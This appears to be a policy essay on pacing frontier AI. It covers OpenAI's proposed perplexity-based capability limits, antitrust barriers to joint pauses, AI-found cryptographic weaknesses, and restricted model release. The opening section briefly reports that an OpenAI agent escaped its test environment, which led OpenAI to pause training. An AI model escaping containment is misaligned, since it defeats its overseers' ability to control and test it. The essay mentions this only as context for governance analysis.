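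### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they said OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped its test environment. The proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

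The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. If the model gave probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually came next at position *i*, its average loss over *N* tokens is

L = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ,

and its perplexity is eᴸ. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 at the time of GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as somebody guessing a coin toss.

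Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on the capability index that Anthropic uses. OpenAI had made o1 much better through reinforcement learning, which comes after the stage that perplexity measures. Kaplan fears that a cap on loss would push laboratories to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

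In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that capability scores among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as scores among the best open models overall, with a 95 percent range of 35 to 75 percent. If closed models behave similarly, a cap on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. It could slow progress by less than that, because developers would move researchers and computing power to whatever the cap did not cover.

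The companies' figures are also hard to compare. Each company measures loss on its own private code, and loss per token depends on how a model divides text. Suppose a model's tokens average four characters and its loss is 0.76 per token, or 0.19 per character. An equally good model whose tokens average five characters would have a loss of 0.95 per token. Measuring loss per character solves that problem, but the companies would still need to use the same test text. Developers could train on a public text, so an outside evaluator would probably have to keep the text secret and run the test. Kaplan's reply includes evaluators inside the laboratories, while The Rupture Brief points out that OpenAI's essays name no outside verifier.

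A cap could also undermine the small group that agreed to it, because other companies catch up while the leaders wait at the limit. Four companies might reach the first limit in 2027, and ten might be there by 2028, which would mean more potential cheats and more laboratories to inspect. This would spread the power to build frontier models but make the next agreement harder to reach.

### What competition law permits

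Even a good agreement might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they normally treat a deal among competitors to limit output as illegal *per se*, which means the companies cannot defend it by pointing to its benefits.

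A joint pause looks a lot like a deal to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, discusses a scheme by Alaga and Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a safety test stops work on it, and others stop work on similar models until someone solves the problem. The legal risk depends on how firmly they commit:

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
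| Each developer decides for itself to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each developer signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Moderate, because one developer's failed test still holds back the others |
| Developers sign a pause agreement with one another | High, because a court could treat it as illegal *per se* |
| A statute orders all of them to pause | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

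The features that would make a pause effective, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, are also evidence of an agreement. Safety may not be a defence. In 1978 engineers told the Supreme Court that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings, and the Court rejected the argument. But Felstead notes that courts sometimes avoid the *per se* rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement. They have never judged an AI pause. Joint safety tests and shared incident reports are much less risky because they don't limit anybody's output.

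In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. These include Amodei's view that coordinating on the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one.

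In 2007 the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to present facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour. OpenAI can say it paused because an agent had escaped, which would have been a good reason whatever Anthropic did. Altman's promise to match Anthropic is harder to defend, but admitting evaluators does not limit output. The case therefore looks weak on the public evidence, though it would look stronger if the companies adopted the common limits OpenAI proposed in November.

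Critics see the requested waiver as self-serving, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown agreed then could preserve Anthropic's lead, although it would also give rivals time to catch up.

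Felstead opposes a general exemption but wants official guidance on safety cooperation, perhaps with a narrow mechanism for pauses. Most of the antitrust experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption and welcomed guidance. Neither guidance nor a promise from the Justice Department would fully protect companies, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue, and private plaintiffs can win three times their losses.

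A statute would solve this problem and answer part of Karpf's objection, because Congress would set the pace. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei had already asked for mandatory tests in June, and his November outline for legislation adds speed limits on AI that improves itself. The premise that a few firms can agree is therefore only partly right. They can agree on principles quickly, but they probably need a government to make a binding agreement lawful and to enforce it.

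### The cryptography findings

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says they were testing unreleased models and informed the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

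This case supports the premise that a small number of firms is easy to supervise. Two companies had dangerous information about the weaknesses, and both told the government before they told the public. If forty developers had had models this capable, one might have published or sold the information. But the government learned of the weaknesses because the companies chose to tell it, so the case is better evidence of cooperation than of effective supervision.

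The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The joint statement did not announce a pause, but the companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

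In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. The announcement supports her argument, since two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that other developers will find some when their models are equally good. OpenAI has also written that frontier capabilities "will not remain confined to a few frontier laboratories".

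Secrecy can still help for a while. Open models have trailed released closed models by six to seven months in cyber security. If the companies withhold the models that found the weaknesses for another three months, defenders might have nine or ten months before an open model can find the same weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching to the newer standards by the middle of 2027, which would be in time. Many other organisations will take much longer. In 2024 the American standards agency, NIST, published a draft plan that allowed some older methods until 2035. Organisations that don't know which algorithms are weak also can't tell which systems to replace first.

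Outsiders can't check the withheld findings either. Britain's cyber security agency confirmed that they were new and valid, but the US government had briefed it, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). A few days earlier, Anthropic had published separate results on lattice-based cryptography. A panel of outside cryptographers quickly concluded that the main attack did not break the American standards but would probably improve. Because those results were public, everyone got an independent assessment of them. It would have been hard to provide one for the withheld weaknesses without also helping attackers.

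### When a state can direct a handful of firms

The NSA has an unusual conflict of interest because it both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. A secret weakness in widely used cryptography helps the agency spy but makes American communications less secure. The agency reportedly knew about a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and used it for spying. After somebody stole its hacking tool, the WannaCry attack of 2017 used the same flaw to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals.

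There is no evidence that the NSA wants to exploit the new findings, and it urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to the newer standards. But if the two leading developers accepted its reported request, a spy agency would influence which cryptography research they do and who learns the results. Although the request was not an order, a company might not feel free to refuse it after the Commerce Department's order of June 2026.

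A government needs much the same access to supervise a few companies as it does to direct them. If it can reach four chief executives in an afternoon, it can stop a dangerous model quickly. It can also ask the companies to keep a weakness secret, cut off a foreign customer or give the army their best model first. More developers would make such requests harder to enforce and hide, particularly if some were abroad.

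The alternative is to keep the number of developers small and restrict what the government may ask of them. A statute could require the government to put its orders in writing and give a reason, and let a court review them, in secret where necessary. Such rules do not help much against an administration willing to break them, so Forethought puts more trust in having several independent centres of power. But competitors under the same government are only partly independent. In June, one order was enough to have Anthropic's best models withdrawn, and OpenAI limited the rollout of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

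### Who waits when release is restricted

Developers also restrict their strongest models by choice. In April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about a dozen launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. The safety argument was that defenders should find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. According to OpenAI, Brockman calls this limited period a "defenders window".

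How much everyone else gains depends on what the chosen partners fix. If Google repairs a flaw in a browser that billions of people use, anyone who updates it is safer. But no partner is likely to look for flaws in software that a regional hospital commissioned for its patient records. To find those, the hospital needs to use the model itself or hire someone who can.

Whether a restriction helps defenders therefore depends on how long it lasts. If open models match the restricted one at hacking after seven months, and the restriction lasts four, the hospital has three months to prepare. If the restriction lasts eight, attackers may have an equivalent model first. Safeguards can also keep defenders from using a model after its general release. Hugging Face had to investigate OpenAI's break-in with a Chinese open-weight model because safeguards on the leading American models blocked its requests.

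Restricted release also gives the partners a commercial advantage. A bank with early access can fix its systems and learn to use the model months before a smaller competitor. An excluded bank has to wait if there is only one developer, but if there are several it may be able to turn to another, unless they all restrict similar models at once.

A developer could instead admit anyone who does a defined job, such as maintaining widely used software or protecting a hospital. Somebody would still have to verify each applicant. If the government does it, foreign defenders may get access last, as they did in June, when a small group of approved American users regained access to Anthropic's models first.
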